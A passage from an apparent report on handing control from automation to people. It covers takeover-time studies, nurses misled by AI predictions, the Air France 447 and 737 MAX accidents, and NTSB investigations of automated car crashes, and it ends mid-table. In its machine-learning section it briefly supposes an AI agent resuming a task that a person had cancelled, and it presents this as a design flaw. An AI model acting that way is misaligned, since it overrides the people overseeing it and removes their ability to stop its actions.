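Researchers agree that takeover time starts with the request, but they disagree about when it ends. In the international standard, it ends at "the start of manual driving". Some researchers take this to mean the moment the driver is physically ready, with hands on the wheel or after pressing a button. Others measure until the first deliberate input, usually a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way down. If a driver grabs the wheel after one second and first turns it after three, a manufacturer could report a takeover time of either one second or three, depending on the definition.

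*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, uses the stricter definition, partly because the time people need to get their hands and feet in place hardly changes from one situation to another. That movement is largely a reflex, so its timing indicates little about whether the driver has understood the road ahead.

### How long people take

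The review takes its main figures from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds. Averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Most values were between about one and four seconds, with a long tail of slower ones.

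Each of the 520 values in Liang and colleagues' data is the average (or adjusted median) for a group of drivers, although they describe the data as 520 takeovers. Individual drivers vary more than group averages do. In a 2017 experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, cited in Wang and Zhou's *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds when there was no emergency.

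A time budget equal to the average would therefore fail many drivers. In one experiment in the review, younger drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79. Suppose their times followed a lognormal distribution, a right-skewed curve in which the logarithms of the times form an ordinary bell curve. The mean and standard deviation then determine the whole curve:

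$$\sigma^2 = \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{1.79^2}{3.61^2}\right) \approx 0.22, \qquad \mu = \ln 3.61 - \frac{\sigma^2}{2} \approx 1.17$$

The share of drivers who have made no input by time *T* is the area under the standard bell curve to the right of (ln *T* − μ)/σ.

| Time budget | Drivers who have not yet made an input |
|---|---|
| 3.61 seconds (the mean) | 41% |
| 5 seconds | 18% |
| 7 seconds | 5% |
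| 10 seconds | 0.8% |

Without a fallback, the handover in the previous section's worked example needed about 98% of drivers to respond in time. On this curve, reaching 98% takes about 8.4 seconds, which would leave the drivers no time to steer round anything.

The table probably overstates the failures at short time budgets, because these drivers were in no hurry and some would have been quicker in an emergency. But published average takeover times tend to be too low. Zhang and colleagues point out that studies leave out participants who never respond, since they have no time to record.

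### What makes people slower or faster

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiments, which is the best evidence of cause and effect because everything else stays the same. These are the average differences:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget rather than a shorter one | +1.35 seconds |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 seconds |
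| Eyes closed beforehand, rather than alert with no task | +1.19 seconds* |
| Other traffic, rather than none | +0.49 seconds* |
| Hands-free visual task, rather than no task | +0.29 seconds |
| Some takeover request, rather than none | −0.58 seconds |
| Second takeover, rather than the first | −1.00 second |
| Sound or vibration, rather than a visual alert alone | −1.41 seconds* |

*Five or fewer studies.

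Holding a phone slows a takeover more than looking at a screen does, apparently because moving the arms back to the wheel takes longer than noticing and understanding the alert. In a statistical model of all 129 studies, handheld devices also slow takeovers, but by less, about 0.6 seconds. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not use handheld devices if an urgent takeover is possible, and that a mounted display could be safer. Alerts need sound or vibration because someone watching a film can miss a light on the dashboard. Beyond that, new kinds of alert make little difference to how quickly drivers take over.

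Age had no consistent effect, even in experiments that compared people in their twenties with people of about 70. Older drivers may make up for slower reactions by taking over promptly when they don't strictly need to, or by getting less absorbed in the other task.

Urgency had the clearest effect. An earlier review, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, found average takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds for time budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds. Drivers with more time check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before taking over. Takeover time therefore reflects what drivers choose to do as well as what they can do, so a designer cannot assume that a time measured under one budget will hold under another. This complicates Scerri and colleagues' formula, in which the chance of an answer by a given moment does not depend on when the agent will take back control.

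In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, a newer meta-analysis of 51 studies, Sekadakis and Yannis (2025) found that takeover times were about 11% shorter for each step up in traffic volume and about 37% longer when requests were urgent. They suggest that traffic makes drivers more attentive. Their figures come from a regression across studies, and studies with heavy traffic may differ in other ways too. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite on both points by comparing conditions within single experiments, which is stronger evidence, although only a few of those experiments varied traffic. In one that did, young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic.

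### How much time to give

Many experiments give drivers seven seconds to take over, following a 2013 study by Gold and colleagues that compared five seconds with seven. Even with seven seconds, drivers in that study understood the situation poorly. Recommendations from the experiments in Liang and colleagues' review range from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because the experiments test different situations and partly because they use different criteria for success. Mercedes-Benz gives drivers ten seconds on the road. Giving drivers more time is hard because the car has to detect the problem from further away. At 120 km/h, a car travels 233 metres in seven seconds and 333 metres in ten.

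The review proposes that outcomes follow an inverted U as the time budget grows. If the budget is shorter than the driver's takeover time, the driver overreacts or crashes. Outcomes improve as the budget grows past that point, then level off and slowly get worse. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm, or go back to what they were doing. In one experiment with two-stage warnings, drivers paid more attention to their other task when the warnings were nine seconds apart instead of seven.

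The curve is a sketch without numbers, and Liang and colleagues say that researchers still need to measure it. The evidence is much better for the rise than for the decline. Liang and colleagues expect the decline to be moderate and to affect comfort and efficiency more than safety. Older participants in one of the studies preferred 45 seconds to 15. When a designer is unsure, a time budget slightly too long therefore seems a smaller mistake than one slightly too short.

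No fixed time budget suits everyone, so Liang and colleagues used their simulator experiment to design an adaptive one. They define the *takeover buffer* as the time left in the budget after the driver's first deliberate input, and drivers with a buffer of five or six seconds did best. All the drivers avoided the crash, but heavier traffic worsened all six measures of safety and experience. The memory tasks lowered the minimum time to collision and made drivers more worried and less satisfied, but did not significantly change how hard they braked or steered.

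That result is weaker than it sounds. Drivers in the experiment always had seven seconds to take over, so those with a six-second buffer had responded within about a second. The experiment therefore compared quick responses with slow ones, and did not test what happens when the same driver gets more time.

Most drivers wanted more than seven seconds to take over. Liang and colleagues used the drivers' stated preferences to derive a rule for how much time to give each driver. The rule adds 6.35 seconds to the driver's predicted takeover time if the prediction is three seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is more. The average error, measured against the time drivers said they wanted, was 13% smaller with this rule than with a fixed seven seconds. But the rule gives nearly everyone more than seven seconds, so a fixed budget of eight or nine might have done just as well. It also, oddly, gives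 some slower drivers less time than faster ones. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 2.9 seconds gets 9.25 seconds, while a driver with a prediction of 3.1 gets only 8.4.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet driven with this rule. A real car would also have to predict the takeover time before issuing the request. Sensors in the wheel and pedals can show whether the driver is physically ready, but judging mental state from signals such as heart rate is much less reliable. The basic idea still seems sound, since there is good reason to issue the request earlier when the car detects that its driver is holding a phone.

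### Responding fast and responding well

Sekadakis and Yannis found that shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking, sharper swerving, less stable lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. In the Delft experiment, by contrast, the quicker drivers braked more gently and kept a greater distance. The two results are compatible. When all drivers have the same seven seconds, responding early leaves more room to manoeuvre. Across experiments, short takeover times come mostly from emergencies, in which people drive roughly. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise designers to give drivers enough time rather than aim for a low average takeover time.

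Wang and Zhou collected recordings of 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers, almost all of whom were using partial automation and many of whom stepped in without a request. They analyzed 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off.

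Some of this is simple mechanics. If *s* is the gap and *c* the closing speed, the time to collision is *s*/*c*. It starts to rise only when the car is slowing, relative to the vehicle ahead, at a rate greater than

$$\frac{c^2}{s}$$

With a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, a driver would have to brake at about 3.3 metres per second squared to keep the time to collision from falling. A driver who braked at 2 metres per second squared would stop closing after 25 metres and avoid the collision, but the time to collision would fall at first. The 78.5% therefore includes many cases of competent braking. Other cases came much closer to a collision. Reviewers labelled 323 events as rapid closing, and in 40% of those the time to collision dropped below two seconds after the takeover.

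The moment the driver touched the brake is only the start of the takeover. In about two-thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun the action before the system switched off, usually by less than a tenth of a second. A log that records only the switch to manual control can therefore make drivers look slightly slower than they were.

### Seeing the hazard without acting

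Drivers can also watch a hazard approach and do nothing. Researchers at Volvo Cars tested this on a track with 106 drivers, in real cars whose automation was highly reliable but still needed supervision (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018, *Automation Expectation Mismatch*). After 30 minutes of uneventful driving, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag. The test car did not deal with the obstacle, so the driver had to.

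Reminders from the car had kept the drivers' hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the object. Telling drivers explicitly about the system's limits and their own responsibility did not prevent these crashes. Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers expected the car to act and did not understand that they needed to.

With only 76 drivers, the true crash rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 39%, and a garbage bag is less frightening than a lorry. But even 19% would be a serious problem for driver monitoring, which mostly checks eyes and hands, because these drivers would have passed those checks. They crashed even though they kept watching, whereas Bainbridge worried that people would stop watching. Victor and colleagues recommend designing the car either to not rely on the driver at all, or to have the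 driver share control throughout, so that the driver cannot mistake it for a car that drives itself.

### Nurses and misleading predictions

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a medical experiment that found a similar effect when people had to make a decision rather than steer. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to assess ten patients and rate their concern about each on a scale up to 10. Every case included the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details. Participants worked under four conditions: with no AI help, with an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, with AI notes highlighting relevant data, and with both.

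A good assessment meant high concern for patients who turned out to be emergencies and low concern for the others. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers' own account, reports that compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

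The fall can exceed 100% because the score reflects how well participants told emergencies apart from other patients. Suppose that without AI they rated emergencies four points higher than other patients. A 100% fall would leave no difference, and a 120% fall would leave emergencies rated 0.8 points lower. Participants shown the worst AI predictions therefore did about as well as guessing, or slightly worse, on cases that nurses without AI had handled easily.

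The highlighted data made little difference, even when it contradicted the prediction. Rayo said the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". Follow-up analyses suggested that participants could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones, so the researchers do not think the participants were lazy or deliberately left the decision to the program.

Nearly all the participants were students, and they were rating past cases on a screen rather than seeing patients. The largest losses came from the most misleading predictions, so we can't infer from them whether a tool that is usually right would help or harm overall. The sample was large, however, and the result is a problem for the deferral rules in the previous section, which assume that the expert's errors are independent of the program's. In this experiment, the experts' errors depended on the predictions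 they had just seen. When a program refers a case because it is unsure, it might be better to send the data without its prediction.

### What simulators leave out

Of the 129 studies in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis, only five used a real car. People in a simulator know that they cannot be hurt, which may make them respond more slowly than on the road. Real fear could also make them steer too hard, which simulators are poorly suited to test. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real cars, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. The drivers and situations also differed, so the gap doesn't show how much fear affects response times. Zhang and colleagues think that simulators may still correctly show which conditions make people slower, even if the exact times are wrong.

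Simulators also cannot reproduce months of uneventful driving. In the Delft experiment, participants practiced for ten minutes and then went through nine takeover requests, each of which came within a minute. In most of the studies in the meta-analysis, each participant went through several conditions, and people took over about a second faster the second time. Someone whose car makes its first request after half a year is likely to be slower than these averages suggest, but the experiments don't show by how much. Even the drivers on Volvo's test track had only half an hour to get used to the automation.

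The participants are unusual too. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) tested 41 people with an average age of 23, who had all slept normally and avoided alcohol and hard exercise for the previous day. Selecting participants this way is sensible for getting clean measurements, but it leaves out the drivers most likely to miss a takeover request.

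Serious accidents may come from the drivers who respond very late or not at all. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) describes collisions as outliers in the distribution of takeover times, and experiments are too small to find the most extreme outliers. Even if all 4,556 participants in the meta-analysis had responded to their first request, this would rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about one in 1,500. At that rate, if a fleet of cars issued a million requests a year, drivers would fail to respond to more than 600 of them.

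## Aircraft accident reports: automation that let go and automation that would not

Accident investigators see rare failures that experiments miss, including two nearly opposite kinds in aviation. In 2009, the autopilot of an Airbus disconnected, and two surprised pilots lost control of an aircraft that could still fly. In 2018 and 2019, software on two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

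### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. Nearly four hours later, over the Atlantic, the captain was resting and two copilots were in charge of the Airbus A330. The BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, concluded in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that ice crystals then probably blocked the aircraft's three Pitot probes. These forward-facing tubes measure the pressure of the oncoming air, which the computers use to calculate airspeed. Such a blockage usually clears by itself within a minute or two.

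Without consistent airspeeds, the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight controls also changed to a mode with fewer protections. An aircraft stalls when the angle between its wings and the oncoming air, the *angle of attack*, becomes too steep and the wings lose lift. The remedy is to lower the nose. In its normal mode, the A330 cannot stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back, but after the mode change the same input could cause a stall.

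The flight recorders supplied these times, in UTC:

| Time | Since disconnection | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | 0 s | Autopilot disconnects; one copilot takes the controls and pulls the nose up |
| 02:10:16 | 11 s | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 02:10:36 | 31 s | The left-hand airspeed display is correct again |
| 02:10:51 | 46 s | The stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds |
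| 02:11:42 | 97 s | The captain returns; within seconds the stall warning stops |
| 02:14:28 | 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea |

The pilot flying raised the nose to 11 degrees in ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, losing speed all the way. The other copilot asked several times for a descent, but the pilot flying lowered the nose too little to stop the climb. Neither copilot ever mentioned the stall warning. When it became continuous, the pilot flying applied full thrust and kept pulling back. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet and then fell at roughly 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up.

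The stall warning had a serious flaw. Below 60 knots, the computers discarded the angle-of-attack readings, because so little air flows past the sensors at that speed that the readings could cause false alarms. During the stall, the measured speed dropped below 60 knots, so the warning stopped even though the angle of attack was above 40 degrees. When the pilot flying correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, the pilot flying then made the mistake of pulling back, and the warning stopped. The BEA judged that by then the crew probably could not have recovered anyway.

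### A fast takeover with the wrong input

The pilots had 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning, whereas drivers in a typical simulator study get seven. The pilot flying took over almost immediately, which would have counted as an excellent result in a study of takeover times. But the BEA's simulation showed that if the pilot had not touched the stick, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left with little change in pitch or altitude.

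This kind of handover is the hardest because one fault both disconnects the automation and removes the information a person needs to take over. On flight 447, the fault that caused the handover also made the pilots more likely to fail, whereas the earlier roadworks calculation assumed that the cause of a request did not affect how well the driver coped. The fault took away the pilots' airspeed readings and stall protection, and it set off a string of messages about secondary failures. The computers had detected that the speeds were inconsistent but displayed no message about it. A separate alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds, which made the stall warning harder to notice.

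The display's *flight director*, a pair of bars that show the pilot how to steer, disappeared and came back several times. Unlike the autopilot, which stayed off unless a pilot re-engaged it, the bars returned automatically whenever enough readings agreed. When the stall warning began, they were wrongly indicating a slight nose-up input. The BEA thinks the pilot flying may have followed them, or may have mistaken the shaking of the stall for a sign of excessive speed, but it could not establish either.

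The BEA compared this crew with those in 13 earlier cases in which A330s or similar A340s lost reliable airspeed in cruise. It found no sign that any of the earlier crews had followed the prescribed procedure, and four had not recognised the problem. If none had followed it and the cases were representative, we can be 95% confident that at most about one crew in five would do so. All 13 aircraft still stayed within safe limits, mostly because their pilots held a steady attitude or descended. The long pull on the stick therefore set this crew apart, since not following the procedure was normal. The first sharp pull had a precedent in 2003, when both pilots of a TAM A330 pulled up after their autopilot disconnected. Those pilots pushed the nose down when the stall warning sounded, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

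The copilots of flight 447 had practised an airspeed failure in a simulator, but not at high altitude or with the many messages they received on the flight. They had not been trained to fly by hand at cruising altitude because the autopilot normally does that, an example of the loss of skill that Bainbridge described.

### Software that kept re-engaging

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose further up when the angle of attack is already high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that MCAS activated when the pilots were flying by hand, the flaps were up and the measured angle of attack passed a threshold.

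Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later if the angle of attack still read high. A faulty sensor can read high for the whole flight, so the cycle could continue until the pilots used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim.

On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS, a system that Boeing had not disclosed to the pilots, used only the faulty left sensor and pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push until the last few, which they corrected only in part, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, with a different crew. That captain eventually set the trim switches to cutout, set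 them back, saw the problem return, and set them to cutout again for the rest of the flight. According to *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), that crew left an incomplete defect entry and nobody fixed the fault.

On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the right. The recorder data indicate that the crew used the cutout switches after MCAS had pushed the nose down twice. But the stabiliser was still tilted nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the control column to hold the aircraft level. The data show two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, so the switches were probably back on. Five seconds after those inputs, MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

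### Safety ratings that assumed a quick response

Both manufacturers had analysed these failures in advance and rated them "major", a grade well below catastrophic, relying on the crew to handle them. Airbus rated the loss of airspeed readings as major because pilots had a procedure and training for it. Between February 2005 and March 2009, it learned of 16 incidents in which ice or water had probably blocked at least two probes. It kept the rating each time, and a "major" failure did not require it to notify the regulator.

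Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted MCAS input, trim against it immediately and, if it continued, follow their memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft. Boeing also tested them with pilots in a simulator, where engineers made the stabiliser move as it would under MCAS but did not simulate the sensor failure that would cause the movement. The test pilots therefore had to deal only with the stabiliser movement. On the real flights, the faulty sensor reading also set off the stick shaker (a stall warning that vibrates the control column) and alerts that the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed.

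NTSB investigators checked the assumptions by reading Boeing's safety analysis, asking how the company had run the tests, and comparing its predictions with recorder data from the three flights. Each crew responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The investigators did not run a new trial with pilots, and they worked from preliminary accident reports. They also chose flights on which the fault had occurred, two of which had crashed, so the comparison can't be used to estimate how often crews would cope. It is still strong evidence against assuming that trained pilots would reliably respond at once. The NTSB stressed that it was not analysing the pilots' actions.

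The rating determined how much protection the design needed. If an engineer assumes that a person will catch a failure, the failure looks less severe, and the system can have fewer safeguards against it. The design then depends on an untested assumption about how well that person will take over.

### How the investigators worked

Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, maintained by the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, sets the rules for accident inquiries. These are no-blame safety investigations, and several countries can take part. France led the inquiry into flight 447 because the aircraft was on its register and had crashed in international waters. Indonesia and Ethiopia led the MAX inquiries, and the NTSB joined them because the aircraft was designed and built in the United States. The NTSB was therefore in a good position to examine how Boeing had certified MCAS.

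Manufacturers contribute knowledge that nobody else has. After the flight 447 crash, Airbus flew tests at high angles of attack and found that the shaking would have become unmistakable about six seconds after the continuous stall warning began. Relying on the manufacturer for such tests creates a conflict of interest, but the BEA could compare the results with recorded data, and it invited all participants in the inquiry to comment on its draft.

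The data came from two recorders, one for flight parameters and one for cockpit sound. They lay about 3,900 metres down, and search teams took 23 months to recover them. Investigators had all 1,300 flight parameters within days of the recorders' arrival in Paris. Until then, they had relied mainly on maintenance messages that the aircraft had transmitted automatically. They had taken one message as a sign that the crew had selected a particular display mode, but the recorder showed that the crew never selected it.

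The recorders stored the airspeed shown on the left-hand display but not the right-hand one, where the pilot flying sat, so investigators had to calculate what that pilot probably saw. The BEA again recommended cameras facing the instrument panel, after ten years of similar recommendations had led to no real progress.

Annex 13 does not prevent prosecutions. In 2023, a French court acquitted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter, finding some imprudence but no indisputable causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). In May 2026, an appeals court convicted both companies, calling them "solely and entirely responsible", as reported in AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). Each received the maximum fine of €225,000, and both said they would appeal, according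 to Newsday (2026). The BEA's list of causes, by contrast, includes the pilots' inputs, training, cockpit design and the failure to learn from earlier incidents. The court was judging criminal guilt, while the BEA was identifying causes, so the conviction does not show that the BEA was wrong about the pilots.

### Which changes came quickly

The hardware changed fastest. Air France fitted a newer probe to the first of its A330s and A340s on 30 May 2009, the day before flight 447 took off, and to the rest by 11 June. Extra simulator sessions on unreliable airspeed, including at high altitude, began that summer. The European regulator, EASA, banned the old probe from A330s and A340s, but new certification standards for ice crystals were still in preparation when the BEA published its final report in 2012.

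Assumptions about pilots were much harder to change. After the accident, EASA's test pilots tried multiple probe blockages in an Airbus simulator, and the agency confirmed the "major" rating. This offers little reassurance, because test pilots evaluating a blocked probe already know the diagnosis, which the crew of flight 447 never reached. The BEA had also asked EASA to study a dedicated warning for when the computers detect such a fault. According to the NTSB, that recommendation was closed in February 2019, about a month before the second MAX crash, with a response graded only "partially adequate".

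Nine days after the Lion Air MAX crash, the FAA told pilots how to recognise the fault and instructed them to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crash four months later showed that the instruction was not enough, and regulators then grounded the aircraft. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* describes how Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both sensors. Boeing also limited MCAS to one activation each time the angle of attack rises. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, with simulator training for its pilots.

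The NTSB's seven recommendations of September 2019 applied to more than this one aircraft. The board asked the FAA to make manufacturers account for every alert a failure might trigger, to develop better ways of testing assumptions about pilots, and to require systems that help crews find the most urgent action. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew. It also set a two-year deadline after which new airliners would need modern crew-alerting systems. In 2022, Congress lifted that deadline for two MAX models awaiting approval, in return for other safety features. Work on testing methods was still under way in 2023, when a General Aviation Manufacturers Association working group was drawing up recommendations on pilot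 response times and on how to choose representative pilots for tests (GAMA, 2023).

### What carries over to machine learning

Neither aircraft used machine learning. Engineers had written the rules for the automation, and investigators could read them. The BEA recalculated how the control surfaces of flight 447 should have moved in response to the pilots' inputs, and the results matched the recorded data, which ruled out a fault in the flight controls. The stall warning was silent because of a 60-knot limit that anyone could understand and an engineer could change.

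If the developer has kept the exact version of a learned model, investigators can still replay the recorded inputs and vary them to see what changes the output. But they may find no readable rule that explains the failure. Retraining the model may remove the fault and introduce another elsewhere, so a repair needs much broader testing than a changed speed limit does. Some of the old methods will remain useful because ordinary code often surrounds a learned component. In a car, for example, a neural network might identify the roadworks while a conventional rule decides when to sound the chime, and investigators can read that rule as easily as they read MCAS.

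The findings about people transfer better. Trained pilots with a colleague beside them misread a failure that came with several alarms, and there is little reason to expect an untrained driver alone in a car to do better. The aircraft cases are less useful for deciding when to hand over control, since an airliner in flight cannot stop safely.

MCAS also shows that an override should last until the person chooses to end it. Pilots could interrupt the software with the trim switches, but only for five seconds at a time. An AI agent that resumed a cancelled task by itself would have the same flaw.

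The driving experiments are a direct counterpart to Boeing's simulator tests. Most of them sound a takeover request while the driver has a clear view and working instruments. A developer who wants to know whether people can take over when a camera fails in heavy rain should test them in heavy rain, with the display showing what it would show if the camera had failed.

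## Car crash investigations: when the driver was expected to step in

Carmakers assume that any driver will notice a fault and correct it within seconds, much as Boeing assumed trained pilots would. Since 2016, the NTSB has investigated a series of crashes in which an automated car drove into something and the driver reacted too late or not at all.

Three failures can lead to a crash when the driver is expected to step in. The car may make no takeover request, it may make one too late to be useful, or the driver may be in no state to respond. The right remedy depends on which failure occurred. A louder chime, for example, would not help if the car never detected the hazard. Investigators and companies proposed remedies after the early crashes, and the later crashes give some idea of how well those remedies work.

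### Williston and Tempe

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla running on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing its path, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot judged whether drivers were engaged by measuring the force they applied to the steering wheel. It was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected force for only 25 seconds, about 1% of that time, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). A hand can rest on a wheel without turning it, so the driver may have been holding the wheel for longer. But a hand on the wheel is weak evidence of where the driver is looking. The NTSB asked carmakers to find a better way of checking that drivers were engaged, and to stop their systems from running on roads they were not designed for.

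Uber's crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 involved a different safeguard, an operator paid to monitor a self-driving test car. The car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. According to the NTSB's 2019 accident report, radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph. Over the next four seconds, the software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each switch, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was moving into the car's path. It detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact.

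Even then the car did not brake, because Uber had programmed the software to hold back braking for one second while it checked the hazard. Uber worried that false alarms would otherwise make its cars brake hard unnecessarily. It relied on the operator to respond during that second, but the car did not signal that the delay had begun. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been looking at a phone on and off throughout the trip, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked afterwards. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

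An alert at first detection, when the car was about 110 metres away, might have given even an operator who was looking at a phone enough time to stop. With the average takeover time from the experiments, 2.72 seconds, the car would have travelled 54 metres before the operator reacted and about 28 more under firm braking. This calculation is generous because the software had not yet identified a danger, and nobody could tolerate a car that sounded an alarm at every unidentified object. Still, the distraction alone did not make the crash inevitable. Uber later removed the delay and put a second person in its test cars.

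Private owners cannot be expected to bring a second person. Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a barrier in Mountain View, California, while its driver played a game on a phone. The NTSB then called for performance standards for driver monitoring. By 2024, Ford was selling cars with much of what the Board had asked for, including a camera that tracked the driver's eyes and software that limited hands-free driving to mapped highways.

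### Two Fords and two stationary cars

Within eight days in early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es drove into stationary cars at night while running BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, in hands-free mode. The NTSB investigated both crashes together.

| | San Antonio, 24 February | Philadelphia, 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph (roadworks) |
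| Braking or evasive steering, by driver or car | None | None |
| Longest time the stationary car could have been in view | About 12 seconds | About 5 seconds |
| Driver's gaze in the last 5 seconds, as the car classified it | On the road for 1 second in total | On the road throughout |
| Last alert to look at the road | 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |

In San Antonio, a Honda had stopped in the centre lane of a straight, lit motorway. Its driver, who died, had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas standard for drunk driving, but the NTSB could not establish why the car was there. A woman driving without automation ahead of the Ford had changed lanes to avoid the Honda. She said she had moved faster than usual but had not jerked the car. An attentive driver could clearly have avoided this crash.

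The Philadelphia crash is harder to judge. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A third car, a Hyundai Genesis, swerved round them just ahead of the Ford. The Ford's main BlueCruise module recorded only the last two seconds before impact. By then the Genesis had moved into the next lane, so the Ford driver had a clear view of the stopped cars for between two and five seconds. The NTSB still concluded that she had enough opportunity to react. If the view opened only two seconds before impact, many participants in the takeover experiments would have failed too. The conclusion is easier to accept for a driver who kept to the 45 mph limit, because she would have had up to eight seconds, and the swerving car was itself a warning.

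### Why the cars did not brake

Both Fords had automatic emergency braking switched on. They also had adaptive cruise control, which slows the car for traffic ahead. Ford designed the cruise control so that above 65 mph it ignores any vehicle its sensors have never registered as moving. At long range, a sign or a bridge support can look like a stopped car, and a car that brakes for a bridge may cause a crash behind it.

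Emergency braking had no such speed limit, but it needed the highest of six confidence levels from the combined radar and camera data. In Philadelphia, the system tracked the Genesis until 1.8 seconds before impact, then registered nothing ahead for more than a second. It detected the Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, at the lowest confidence level. It requested a collision warning within the last 0.2 seconds, but the recording does not show whether the warning sounded. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of these systems to respond to a stationary car at night at such speeds.

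Ford and Uber had therefore made similar compromises. Each company reduced false alarms by making its software slower to act on a real hazard, and relied on the driver to compensate for the delay. The drivers did not know when this was necessary. The Mach-E's manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but did not mention the 65 mph rule for stationary vehicles.

The NTSB's finding that unfamiliarity with the system's capabilities played no part in either crash is difficult to reconcile with its own evidence. The San Antonio driver had owned the car for 11,970 miles and evidently knew how to use BlueCruise, but that does not show the driver knew the system ignores stopped cars above a certain speed. The NTSB never interviewed the Philadelphia driver and says it could not determine how familiar she was with BlueCruise.

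### A timer that a glance could reset

BlueCruise monitors the driver with a camera mounted on the steering column. Software uses the driver's eyes and head position to estimate which part of the car or road the driver is looking at. If the driver looks away from the road for five continuous seconds, the system displays an alert, usually with a chime. If the driver keeps looking away, the alerts become more insistent, and eventually the car brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop.

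A single look at the road lasting 0.2 seconds was usually enough to restart the five-second timer. In San Antonio, the recorded sequence before impact was:

| Where the driver looked | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
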